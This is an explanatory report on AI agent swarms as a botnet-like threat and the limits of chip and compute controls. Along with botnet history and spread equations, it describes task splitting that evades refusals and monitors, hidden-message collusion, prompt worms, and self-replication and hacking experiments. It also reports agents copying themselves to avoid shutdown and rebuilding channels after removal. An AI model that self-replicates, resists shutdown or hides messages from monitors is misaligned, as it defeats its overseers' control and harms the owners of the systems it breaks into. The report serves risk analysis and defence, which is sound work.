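# Coordinated AI Agents as a Security Threat, and Whether Controls on Computing Chips Can Limit It

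## Background: AI agents, botnets and controls on computing power

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. A botnet is a network of computers that someone directs towards a common purpose without their owners' consent. Criminals were building botnets long before language models existed, and very large ones still run on simple software. But agents can now write programs, look for weaknesses in other people's systems and work in groups, so a group of them might come to do what a botnet does. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that this could happen across the entire internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) found that security specialists were divided about it.

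Agents also need a lot of computing power, or compute, which botnets have mostly not needed. Most of this compute comes from GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and governments already restrict who may buy the best ones. Whether such restrictions could limit malicious agents depends on where each part of an agent has to run.

### What an agent consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is ordinary software that runs a loop. The model receives its instructions as text and produces a plan and a first step. The harness turns that step into an action, such as running a command or opening a page, and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats. The scaffold supplies the tools, memory and any other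 services. Reid and colleagues define an agent by this loop, so a model that answers once and stops does not qualify.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent with two variables, θ for the model's numerical parameters and Σ for the scaffold, and treats the agent's behaviour as the result of both. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. The agent's goal, notes and passwords are stored in the scaffold, often as plain files, so anyone who copies those files and has access to the same model has in effect copied the agent.

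A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. A customer's harness sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, so the company can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file. Anyone can download the file, run the model on their own or rented hardware and connect it to a free harness such as OpenClaw. The developer does not see this use and cannot recall the file, and users can retrain the model so that it refuses fewer requests.

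Sabin reports that, in a number of cases, Anthropic saw malicious users switch to open models after running into the safeguards on its own model, Claude. Stealing a closed model's weights would also let a thief get around its safeguards, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to hijacking AI companies' internal agents as one way to steal them.

Many agents can run on one set of weights at once, each with its own task and memory. Many agents that pursue a shared aim and exchange information form a swarm, whether or not a human is in charge. Agents can exchange information without conversing. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, also counts agents as interacting when they alter a shared environment, such as a folder of files or a message board. Most commercial use is less coordinated. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 often had several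 agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which start extra agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

### How a botnet works

*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), a guidance document for internet providers, defines a bot as a program that performs tasks on a computer, typically under the control of a remote "bot master" and without the user's understanding. A botnet is a network of bots that can act together on remote instructions. The program gets onto the machine through unpatched software, a weak password, a malicious website or a trick played on the user, and then waits for instructions.

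The channel that carries the orders is called command and control. In early botnets it was often a single chat server, and switching off that server disabled the botnet. Peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected machines pass instructions to one another, are much harder to shut down. Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in 2011, stole banking passwords. *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014) cites estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers and more than $100 million in losses. Because there was no central server to seize, investigators obtained court orders that let them redirect the infected machines' requests for instructions to substitute servers.

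Livingood and colleagues list theft as one use of botnets, along with spam, click fraud, hosting illegal content and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In a DDoS attack, thousands of machines send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users. Each machine has to do very little, so a network of cheap cameras can carry out the attack.

Mirai was malicious software that spread in 2016 among internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs its history from seven months of network data. An infected device tried random internet addresses and, when another device answered, tried a few logins from a list of 62 common or factory-set ones. If one worked, the infected device reported the address to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai there. The newly infected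 device then began its own search while it waited for attack orders.

Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in its first twenty hours. The number doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than in earlier outbreaks such as Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (nine minutes). It settled at 200,000 to 300,000, reached 600,000 in late November 2016 when a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. In September 2016 an attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs exceeded 600 gigabits per second, among the largest on record at the time. But most of the devices were weak, and half the bots that the researchers observed sent fewer than 10,000 probes in search of new victims.

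The same approach now works on a larger scale. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), put their combined size at over three million devices, again mostly video recorders, web cameras and routers. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, roughly fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. The operators sold access to other criminals, and court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru alone. American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers to cut the botnets' command and control.

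The disruption did not last for every botnet. Two months later, Canadian police arrested the alleged administrator of KimWolf. CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* reported that the botnet was running again, according to court records. The seizure had removed servers but not the supply of insecure devices, which one researcher quoted in the article puts at hundreds of millions.

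A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another, and it does not always create a botnet. The Slammer worm of 2003 spread very fast but never formed a botnet because it did not receive commands. Mirai was a botnet that Antonakakis and colleagues call "worm-like", but a botnet can also form without a worm. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. According to Krebs on Security, the boxes were sold with the malicious software already installed, so it did not have to spread between machines.

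### Five features of a botnet

These cases suggest five features by which to judge whether a group of agents is like a botnet.

| Feature | How Mirai had it | What would count in a group of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many nodes | Hundreds of thousands of devices | Many agents, or many machines under the control of a few |
| A common direction | Attack orders from the operators' servers | Orders from a person or a lead agent, or an aim that the agents spread among themselves |
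| Use of machines without consent | The owners of the cameras and routers had agreed to nothing | Agents that run on, or act through, computers whose owners have not agreed to it |
| Growth by recruitment | Infected devices searched for further victims | Agents that bring in new machines, or other people's agents |
| Survival after the loss of parts | Fresh infections made up for lost devices | Activity that continues after someone shuts down some of the agents, accounts or servers |

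Livingood and colleagues define a botnet only by its many nodes, common direction and lack of consent. Growth and survival are not part of the definition, but they vary in degree and explain why some botnets are so much worse than others. Survival is a property of the network as a whole. Restarting a camera cleared Mirai from it, yet the botnet lasted for months because other infected devices kept finding victims.

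The definition also assumes a remote master. Agents that agree on an aim through a shared message board may have no master, but in the table their agreement still counts as a common direction because the effect on a victim would be similar. Stopping agents without a master would be different, however, because there would be no operator to arrest and perhaps no single server to seize.

Whether a group of machines counts as a botnet depends mainly on whether their owners consented to their use. Ten thousand cameras that a stranger controls without their owners' consent are a botnet even before they attack anyone. A thousand AI agents that attack people all day are not a botnet if they run on servers their operator pays for.

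### Agents as operators, agents as bots, and fake personas

People use the phrase "AI botnet" for at least three arrangements, which differ in what they need and in who could stop them.

In one arrangement, AI agents run an ordinary botnet. The bots are still cameras and routers with simple software on them, and the agents do the work of the human operators, such as finding new weaknesses, writing the software and choosing targets. Only the agents need a language model, which a camera could not hold. A few agents on a few machines could direct a network of any size, so this arrangement needs little compute.

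The agents can also be the bots themselves. Someone might install a model and its harness on hijacked computers, or an agent might copy itself onto them. Each computer that runs its own copy must then be powerful enough for the model, and few household devices are. An attacker can avoid this problem by hijacking agents that other people already run. *Regulating AI Agents* treats this form of misuse separately from criminals' use of their own agents.

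*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on supercomputing centres, gives the clearest account of how a hijacking works. A user asks an agent to find out why a job failed. The agent reads a log file containing planted text, which leads it to open files from a different project or start an unrelated job. The attacker has stolen no password, and the system may record nothing unusual because the user's account has permission for each of these actions. However, the actions go beyond the limit implied by the task. Since the owner did agree to have the agent on the machine, consent in the case of hijacked agents has to mean consent to the task at hand.

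The vocabulary is most confused when it describes fake personas on social media. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) notes that a "bot" can be a harmless program that comments on posts, while in security the word means an infected machine. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The same article calls the fake accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016 a "human-driven botnet". They were not a botnet in the security sense because, although the accounts were numerous and had a common direction, running them did not require taking over anyone's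 computer.

Persona swarms also remain largely a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect teams of people and AI to come first.

### Compute controls, training and inference

Compute controls are rules that limit or monitor access to AI computing power. Export controls ban the sale of advanced chips to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to sell to them. A training threshold is an amount of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, above which special rules apply to a model or its developer, such as having to test the model or notify a regulator. Customer checks require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, and may also require them to report very large jobs.

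The effect of these rules on agents depends on the difference between training, which produces a model, and inference, which is running the model to get output. Training a leading model occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and buying or renting that many is hard to hide. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes two operations per weight for every token the model handles. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Producing a million tokens with it, enough for several long novels, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so training takes about 45 million times as many.

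A training threshold therefore applies while someone is training a model and does little to restrict a person who downloads the finished weights. Export controls reduce the number of chips that reach a country, which can slow the training of new models there, but chips already in the country can still run existing models. Customer checks may catch a large training run but miss a small rental, and on a hijacked cloud account they would identify the victim instead of the attacker.

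However, every agent uses compute for inference as long as it works, so a swarm of ten thousand needs roughly ten thousand times as much as a single agent. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to keep going, whereas a swarm needs a model and compute. A company that hosts the model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for the hardware. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". This constraint is strongest when attackers pay for their own compute. It is much weaker when the agents run on stolen GPUs or hijacked accounts, and weaker still when a handful of agents direct a million cameras that run no AI.

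## Threat models: what many agents could do that one could not

A swarm costs more to run than a single agent, so an attacker has reason to pay for a swarm only if it can do something a single agent cannot. Three works set out most of the theory. Schroeder de Witt, in the enlarged version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (April 2026), argues that security in groups of agents is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), classify the ways such groups go wrong. The article on malicious swarms by Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026) deals with public opinion.

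These works show what is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Schroeder de Witt describes threats "not yet widely observed in practice", Hammond and colleagues call most research on AI collusion speculative or limited to simple settings, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as "conditional claims". Since then, some of the threats have materialised. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites three incidents within a year that fit the earlier warnings. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the report by Hammond and colleagues. The three incidents show that the threats are real, but they can't establish how often such incidents occur.

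### A taxonomy of threats

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure according to what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to, such as when one is supposed to check another's work. They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback between agents, lack of trust, goals or abilities that appear only in the group, and security weaknesses specific to groups.

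Schroeder de Witt classifies by type of threat instead, and the list is explicitly incomplete.

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Private data leaks out as agents pass summaries and partial results to one another |
| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide messages or stolen data in ordinary-looking text |
| Exploitation | Some agents live off the computing power, data or work of others |
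| Swarm attacks | Many agents combine their resources against one target |
| Heterogeneous attacks | Agents with different abilities or safeguards each do part of a harmful task |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or manipulate the systems that monitor them |
| Cascade attacks | A local compromise spreads through the network |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents with competing interests exhaust a shared resource or escalate a dispute |
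| Physical attacks | One compromised robot feeds false sensor data to a whole fleet |
| Sociotechnical threats | Agents manipulate people on a large scale |

The same source separates attacks by where the harmful intent comes from. A person may have ordered the attack, a person may have set a broad goal and left the methods to the agents, or the agents' training may have produced the behaviour. These attacks may look the same to the victim, but they need different remedies. For instance, closing an account stops a criminal customer but does not fix a fault in training.

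### Pooled resources

Many agents acting together can get around limits that apply to each participant separately. A website that allows each visitor ten requests a minute can hold back one program, but ten thousand programs can together send 100,000 requests a minute. Both taxonomies therefore treat DDoS attacks as the forerunner of swarm attacks. They also cite "brigading", in which a crowd of accounts votes down or reports harmless posts until a platform hides them.

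Agents can pool information as well as traffic. If fifty agents are each allowed to read only a different part of a confidential file, those limits no longer protect the file once the agents share what they have read.

The advantage of using many agents depends on new accounts or addresses being cheap and on defences that set limits for each one separately. Limiting total activity across accounts, or adding a significant cost to each new identity, removes most of that advantage. Language models add little to brute-force attacks, since a hijacked camera can send traffic just as well. They could matter more when agents pool information, because something has to recognise which fragments belong together.

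Agents can overload a service without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt notes that a coordinating agent with a legitimate task may have other agents do so much at once that the service fails.

### Parallel search for weak points

An attacker needs only one way in, so more attempts mean a better chance of success. Suppose a single agent has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in a system. If 100 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 agents, it is over 99%.

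The formula holds only if the agents search independently. Copies of one model tend to look in the same places and overlook the same things, so the hundredth copy adds less than the formula implies. Agents can avoid some of this duplication by dividing the code between them or using different models.

The gain is also mainly in speed. Anderson reports results from Anthropic in which coordinated swarms found about as many vulnerabilities as individual agents for the same number of tokens, so one agent running a hundred times as long might do as well as a hundred agents. But time matters in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond. Anderson adds that coordination may help with attacks that combine several flaws, since one agent can ask another to look for the weakness it needs.

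Defenders can reduce this advantage by searching the same code first and fixing the flaws they find. This helps little if they find flaws faster than they can install the fixes.

### Division of a harmful task into harmless-looking parts

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this works only if the model recognises the harm. An attacker can try to avoid refusals by splitting a task between models. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker one whose safeguards the experimenters had removed. The capable model handled the difficult parts that looked innocent, and the weaker model handled the easy parts that were openly harmful. On a task that involved producing insecure code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

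The method works only if the task can be divided this way. If a step is both difficult and unmistakably harmful, neither model will complete it. A person or an agent must also keep track of the whole plan, divide it into steps and combine the results. A person could do this with two chat windows, without a swarm, but a lead agent can do it far faster and for many tasks at once.

A monitor that examines each request separately will miss the attack, because no single request looks wrong. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed in this way when a hacking group divided its work among several Claude agents. A monitor that compares requests across agents and accounts has a better chance, if all the requests go through the same company. If they go to different companies, or some go to an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware, no company sees the whole attack.

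### Secret collusion

Agents that work together usually exchange text, which people or other programs can read. Steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one, could make that oversight useless. A language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, according to their probabilities. A sender can use a scrambled secret message to determine those choices instead. A receiver with the same model and the right key can recover the message from the words. In the best schemes, the text has exactly the same statistical properties as ordinary output, so no test of the text alone can reveal the message.

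Today's models can hide information with simpler methods. Hammond and colleagues cite tests by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The rate rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. But the experimenters had told the models to hide a message. Agents that collude without being told to would also need a reason to do so and a way to agree on a code.

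Agreeing on a key used to be a practical obstacle to the undetectable schemes. Schroeder de Witt cites a 2026 method that lets agents agree on a key covertly, without prior arrangement or an outside key service. A botnet could use it to run its command-and-control channel through ordinary conversation, with no suspicious server for investigators to find.

Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software from 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations and by 9% across markets with any competition, according to research cited by Hammond and colleagues. The programs appear to have adapted to one another until neither undercut the other. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) notes that badly specified rewards can produce even hidden communication without any deliberate plan.

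Reading the agents' messages more closely does little against a channel that leaves no trace. Rewording each message before delivery might destroy the hidden content, but Hammond and colleagues point out that watermarks, a related technique, have survived rewording surprisingly well. Limits on what the agents can do are more dependable because they hold even if nobody detects the collusion. For example, an agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever another agent has secretly told it.

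### Spread of a fault through a network

A fault in one agent becomes more serious when others act on its output. The fault may be a false statement, a program that copies itself, or a prompt worm, which is a text instruction that makes the agent reading it pass the instruction on. The standard model of spread comes from the study of infectious disease:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here N is the number of machines or agents that can catch the fault, I is the number that have it at time t, and dI/dt is the rate of change of I. β (beta) is the number of others that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean. As the fault spreads, more attempts hit machines that already have it, so only a fraction 1 − I/N of attempts lead to new infections. γ (gamma) is the rate at which owners clean infected machines, so γ = 0.1 means they clean about a tenth of them each day. A cleaned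 machine can catch the fault again, as a restarted camera could catch Mirai again.

At first, I is tiny compared with N, so 1 − I/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes approximately dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infected machines therefore grows if β is greater than γ and falls if β is smaller. During this early growth, the number doubles every 0.69/(β − γ) days.

Growth ends when clean-ups balance new infections, that is, when βI(1 − I/N) = γI. Dividing by I gives β(1 − I/N) = γ, and rearranging gives the ceiling:

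I = N(1 − γ/β)

In an invented case, 100,000 machines are vulnerable. Each infected machine infects another every two days (β = 0.5), and owners clean infected machines after ten days on average (γ = 0.1). The outbreak levels off at 100,000 × (1 − 0.1/0.5) = 80,000 infected machines. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Case | N | β | γ | Early doubling time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
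| Starting case | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 days | 80,000 |
| Clean-up four times as fast | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.9 days | 20,000 |
| Clean-up six times as fast | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No growth | 0 |
| Half the machines patched, random search | 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 4.6 days | 30,000 |
| Half the machines patched, targeted search | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 days | 40,000 |
| Four-fifths patched, random search | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No growth | 0 |

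Faster clean-up slows the outbreak and lowers the ceiling. The benefit of patching depends on how the worm finds its victims. A worm that tries random addresses, as Mirai did, misses more often when fewer machines are vulnerable, so halving N also halves β. In the example, owners can stop such a worm by patching four machines in five. If an AI agent could identify the remaining vulnerable machines in advance, β would stay at 0.5, and the worm would spread through those machines as fast as before. Partial patching would then protect unpatched machines much less than it did against Mirai.

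*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of equation for AI agents that talk in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer, and only the one asking can infect its partner. If β is the chance of infection in such a conversation, this halves the first term of the equation. The fault therefore spreads only if β is greater than 2γ, and the infected share then levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. A larger population gives little protection, because the time to infect a given share of it grows only with the logarithm of its size. If every exposure leads to infection and no agent recovers, infecting a given share of a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting the same share of a million.

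Defenders can also target this threshold. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places a few guarded agents in the network that detect the harmful item and release a "cure", which spreads between agents the same way the harmful item does. The cure lowers β and raises γ, and it eventually clears the network if it converts infected agents faster than the harmful item converts cured ones. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) uses the same threshold but argues that agents treated with such a cure keep returning to it and lose the variety seen in healthy agents.

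None of these works gives values of β and γ for agents outside simulations. Laboratory measurements of self-copying can help estimate β, but γ depends on how soon real owners notice a problem. In the equation, every machine can also reach every other, whereas firewalls and separate networks confine many real outbreaks. β and γ are fixed in the equation but change in practice. N can change too, as it did when a Mirai variant began to infect home routers.

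Many agents can also fail together without infecting one another. Hammond and colleagues think many agents will likely run on a few similar models, which would share the same weaknesses. Anderson describes a related danger: many agents read the same source, such as a company's central code store, and something in it makes them all misbehave. Cleaning the agents one by one would not help while the source remained. He also describes bad ideas spreading from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found this risk easy to contain so far, but Anderson notes that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. He adds that ideas spread through subliminal associations, with no explicit message, would be much harder to filter out.

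### Fabricated public agreement

The persona swarms that Schroeder and colleagues define, with their lasting identities and varied tone, exploit a weakness in people rather than machines. People partly judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. This is reasonable when the others have made up their own minds, because the average of many independent judgements can be better than an expert's. But a thousand accounts run by one operator look like a thousand opinions while containing no more information than one account. Schroeder de Witt cites behavioural research suggesting that people tend to treat connected sources as independent and give repeated information too much weight.

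A swarm would introduce a claim into many communities at once, in the language and style of each, and its accounts would then like and repeat one another's posts. Schroeder and colleagues identify five developments that make this more feasible than it was for older bots:

- One operator can direct thousands of personas, which adapt to their surroundings and synchronise with a central node from time to time.
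- Agents can map social networks and choose the communities most open to a message.
- Varied, human-like posts get past detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.
- The swarm can test many versions of a message and keep those that work.
- The personas can stay active for years and become familiar members of a community.

The same accounts could harass a politician or journalist and make it look like spontaneous public anger. They could also publish text intended for training language models. The article cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, probably so that software collecting training text will pick them up.

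Fabricated agreement works only if the accounts pass as separate people, the platform shows their posts widely, and people who are still open to persuasion see them. The evidence is weakest for the third condition. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of how costly and slow human operators are, limits that AI could remove. But cheaper posts do not by themselves reach a wider audience, so much of the argument depends on the claim that agents will be better at choosing and entering communities.

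Platforms could weaken a swarm by detecting coordination or making false identities expensive, and the article proposes both. Users may also weaken it if they move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets.

### How far the botnet analogy holds

Ordinary bots carry out fixed instructions, which a person has to change when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues see this as the main difference from agents, which could replan by themselves, divide the work differently or change their methods to avoid a new defence. This would make a swarm of agents harder to disable. When investigators take down a botnet's servers, the bots may have no other way to communicate, but agents could look for one. According to Anderson, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face eventually rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had cleared the original without noticing what it was.

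Anderson also argues that swarms without a human master will tend towards ambitious goals, because agents with large goals have more reason to recruit help and because each attempt to remove swarms leaves the most persistent ones behind. He admits that the evidence is mixed, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack kept to a narrow aim connected with their own evaluation. Hammond and colleagues consider goals that a group has but none of its members do, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could plan. They call this speculative and knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

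This flexibility also creates problems for the attacker. Unlike cameras in a botnet, agents can misunderstand their orders, repeat one another's work or pursue a different goal. Miscoordination and conflict therefore threaten a criminal's swarm as much as a company's.

The other large difference is that every agent needs a running model, while an infected camera does not. This affects N in the spread equation. If an agent carries its own model to each new machine, N excludes nearly all the cameras and routers that made Mirai so large. For a prompt worm, N is the number of vulnerable agents that other people already run, and the victims pay for the compute. If a few agents direct an ordinary botnet from outside, N is as large as it would be without agents, and they can increase it by finding new flaws.

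## Laboratory experiments on agents that copy themselves to other machines

To spread from machine to machine, an agent must find another computer, break into it, transfer its harness and instructions, give the new copy a model to run on, and start it. The new copy must then do the same. Between December 2024 and June 2026, several research groups measured how often AI agents can do these steps without help, first one at a time and then together. Their results are the closest thing to a measurement of β in the spread equation, the rate at which one infected machine infects others.

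### Copying without a break-in

The first studies gave the agent access to a machine, so it did not need to break into one. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, could create running copies of themselves. International statements on AI safety use "red line" to mean an ability that AI systems should not have. A commentary on the study, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, accepted that the models had plausibly crossed the line. It argued that researchers should now ask what kinds of self-replication exist, which systems can manage each kind, and how much the harness contributes.

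A second Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models, many more than the first, in ten trials each. The researchers told the agent to start a copy of itself inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine, and gave it the login details for opening one. Without further instructions, the agent had to transfer its own program and weights, identify and install any missing software, and then start both the model and the harness. A trial succeeded if both were running in the new container and responded to messages.

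Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once. The best two succeeded in seven trials out of ten, and a model with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on general tests tended to copy themselves more often (correlation 0.69). Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent copied itself without an explicit instruction after it came across signs that people were about to shut it down.

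*RepliBench*, published in 2025, is a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, stealing model weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running there for a long time. It found that the five leading models tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. This conflicts with the Fudan result less than it seems to, because the Fudan agents received a suitable machine and had to copy themselves onto it, while *RepliBench* also tests whether agents can obtain a machine and keep running on it.

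### Breaking in without copying

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), from Fudan and other institutions, tested how well agents could break into other machines, a step the earlier studies had left out. They built 300 target servers around 30 publicly known weaknesses. Each server ran one vulnerable program and one or three secure ones, so the agent first had to find out which to attack. The agent received the server's address and some standard security tools, but no information about what was running there.

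Each of the 19 models had three tries at each server, and a server counted as penetrated if any try gave the agent control of the server's command line. On the simpler servers, the success rate ranged from 12% for the weakest model to 69.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to Gemini, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, succeeded on about half of the servers. Extra secure programs offered little protection, as the average success rate was only about 7% higher on servers with one secure program than on servers with three.

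Counting the best of three tries makes the agents look more reliable than they are. If every server were equally hard, a model that succeeded on about one in three tries would break into 69% of the servers within three tries. The agents also relied heavily on existing attack tools. Gemini exploited one weakness that became public after its training data ended, because a standard tool already contained a working attack and the model matched it to the weakness. Such an agent mainly threatens owners who have not installed their updates.

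Luo and colleagues stopped each run once the agent had control. The agent did not have to copy anything, move on to other machines or avoid an active defender.

### Palisade Research's full chain

In May 2026 the security research lab Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested hacking and self-replication together. The researchers built four small web applications, each with a single, fairly simple weakness of a common type. One prompt gave the agent the address of its target and told it to take control of the machine and install a working copy there, but did not describe the weakness. A run succeeded when the model on the new machine answered requests.

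The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models can break into a machine and set up another company's model on it.

The table gives the main results for the first target. The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column includes them.

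| Model that carried out the attack | Runs without a refusal | Administrator control | Working copy | Working copies as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 12 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 27% |

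The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, between the release of Opus 4 in May 2025 and that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Almost all of it came from better system administration rather than better hacking. Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, which shows how easy the target was, but it transferred the weights in only eight of 36 runs and got the model working in two. Over roughly the same period, according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

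Qwen3.6-27B's result is the more worrying one for anyone hoping to limit such agents through hardware. The model ran on a single A100, a data-centre GPU first sold in 2020, and did better than Qwen3.5-122B, an older and much larger model that needed two newer GPUs. It succeeded in 33% of its runs, but with only 48 runs, its true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 47%. GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, but the results are only roughly comparable because the Qwen models used a different harness and handed the copying to a second agent.

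Qwen3.5-122B refused the first task in 77 of 124 runs, but the experimenters could often get past a refusal by describing the same task differently.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could continue the attack. They saved a machine that an agent had set up, used it as the new attacker, and gave it a different target. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of runs at this second step and 6% at the third.

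The experimenters also ran one chain on ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. A person started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine, with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. Each new copy did the same to the next machine, first in Finland and then in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The experimenters had prepared each target and arranged for every copy to find its next target at the same address. If each hop works about one time in three, all three should work about once in 27 attempts. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but an attacker could not count on completing one.

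### What 13,000 copies in twelve hours means

Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from these results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured times and success rates, and assumes that every copy keeps making copies and that targets never run out. With Claude Opus as the attacker, the simulation produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours.

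With unlimited targets, I/N in the spread equation stays at zero, so the number of copies doubles at a constant pace. Growing from one copy to 13,000 in 12 hours takes log₂ 13,000 ≈ 13.7 doublings, or one roughly every 53 minutes (720/13.7), compared with every 75 minutes for Mirai. If nobody cleans any machines (γ = 0), this pace means β ≈ 19, or about 19 new infections a day from each infected machine.

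A simple model gives nearly the same total. Suppose each copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.81 in each round, and twelve hours allow 16 rounds:

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,300

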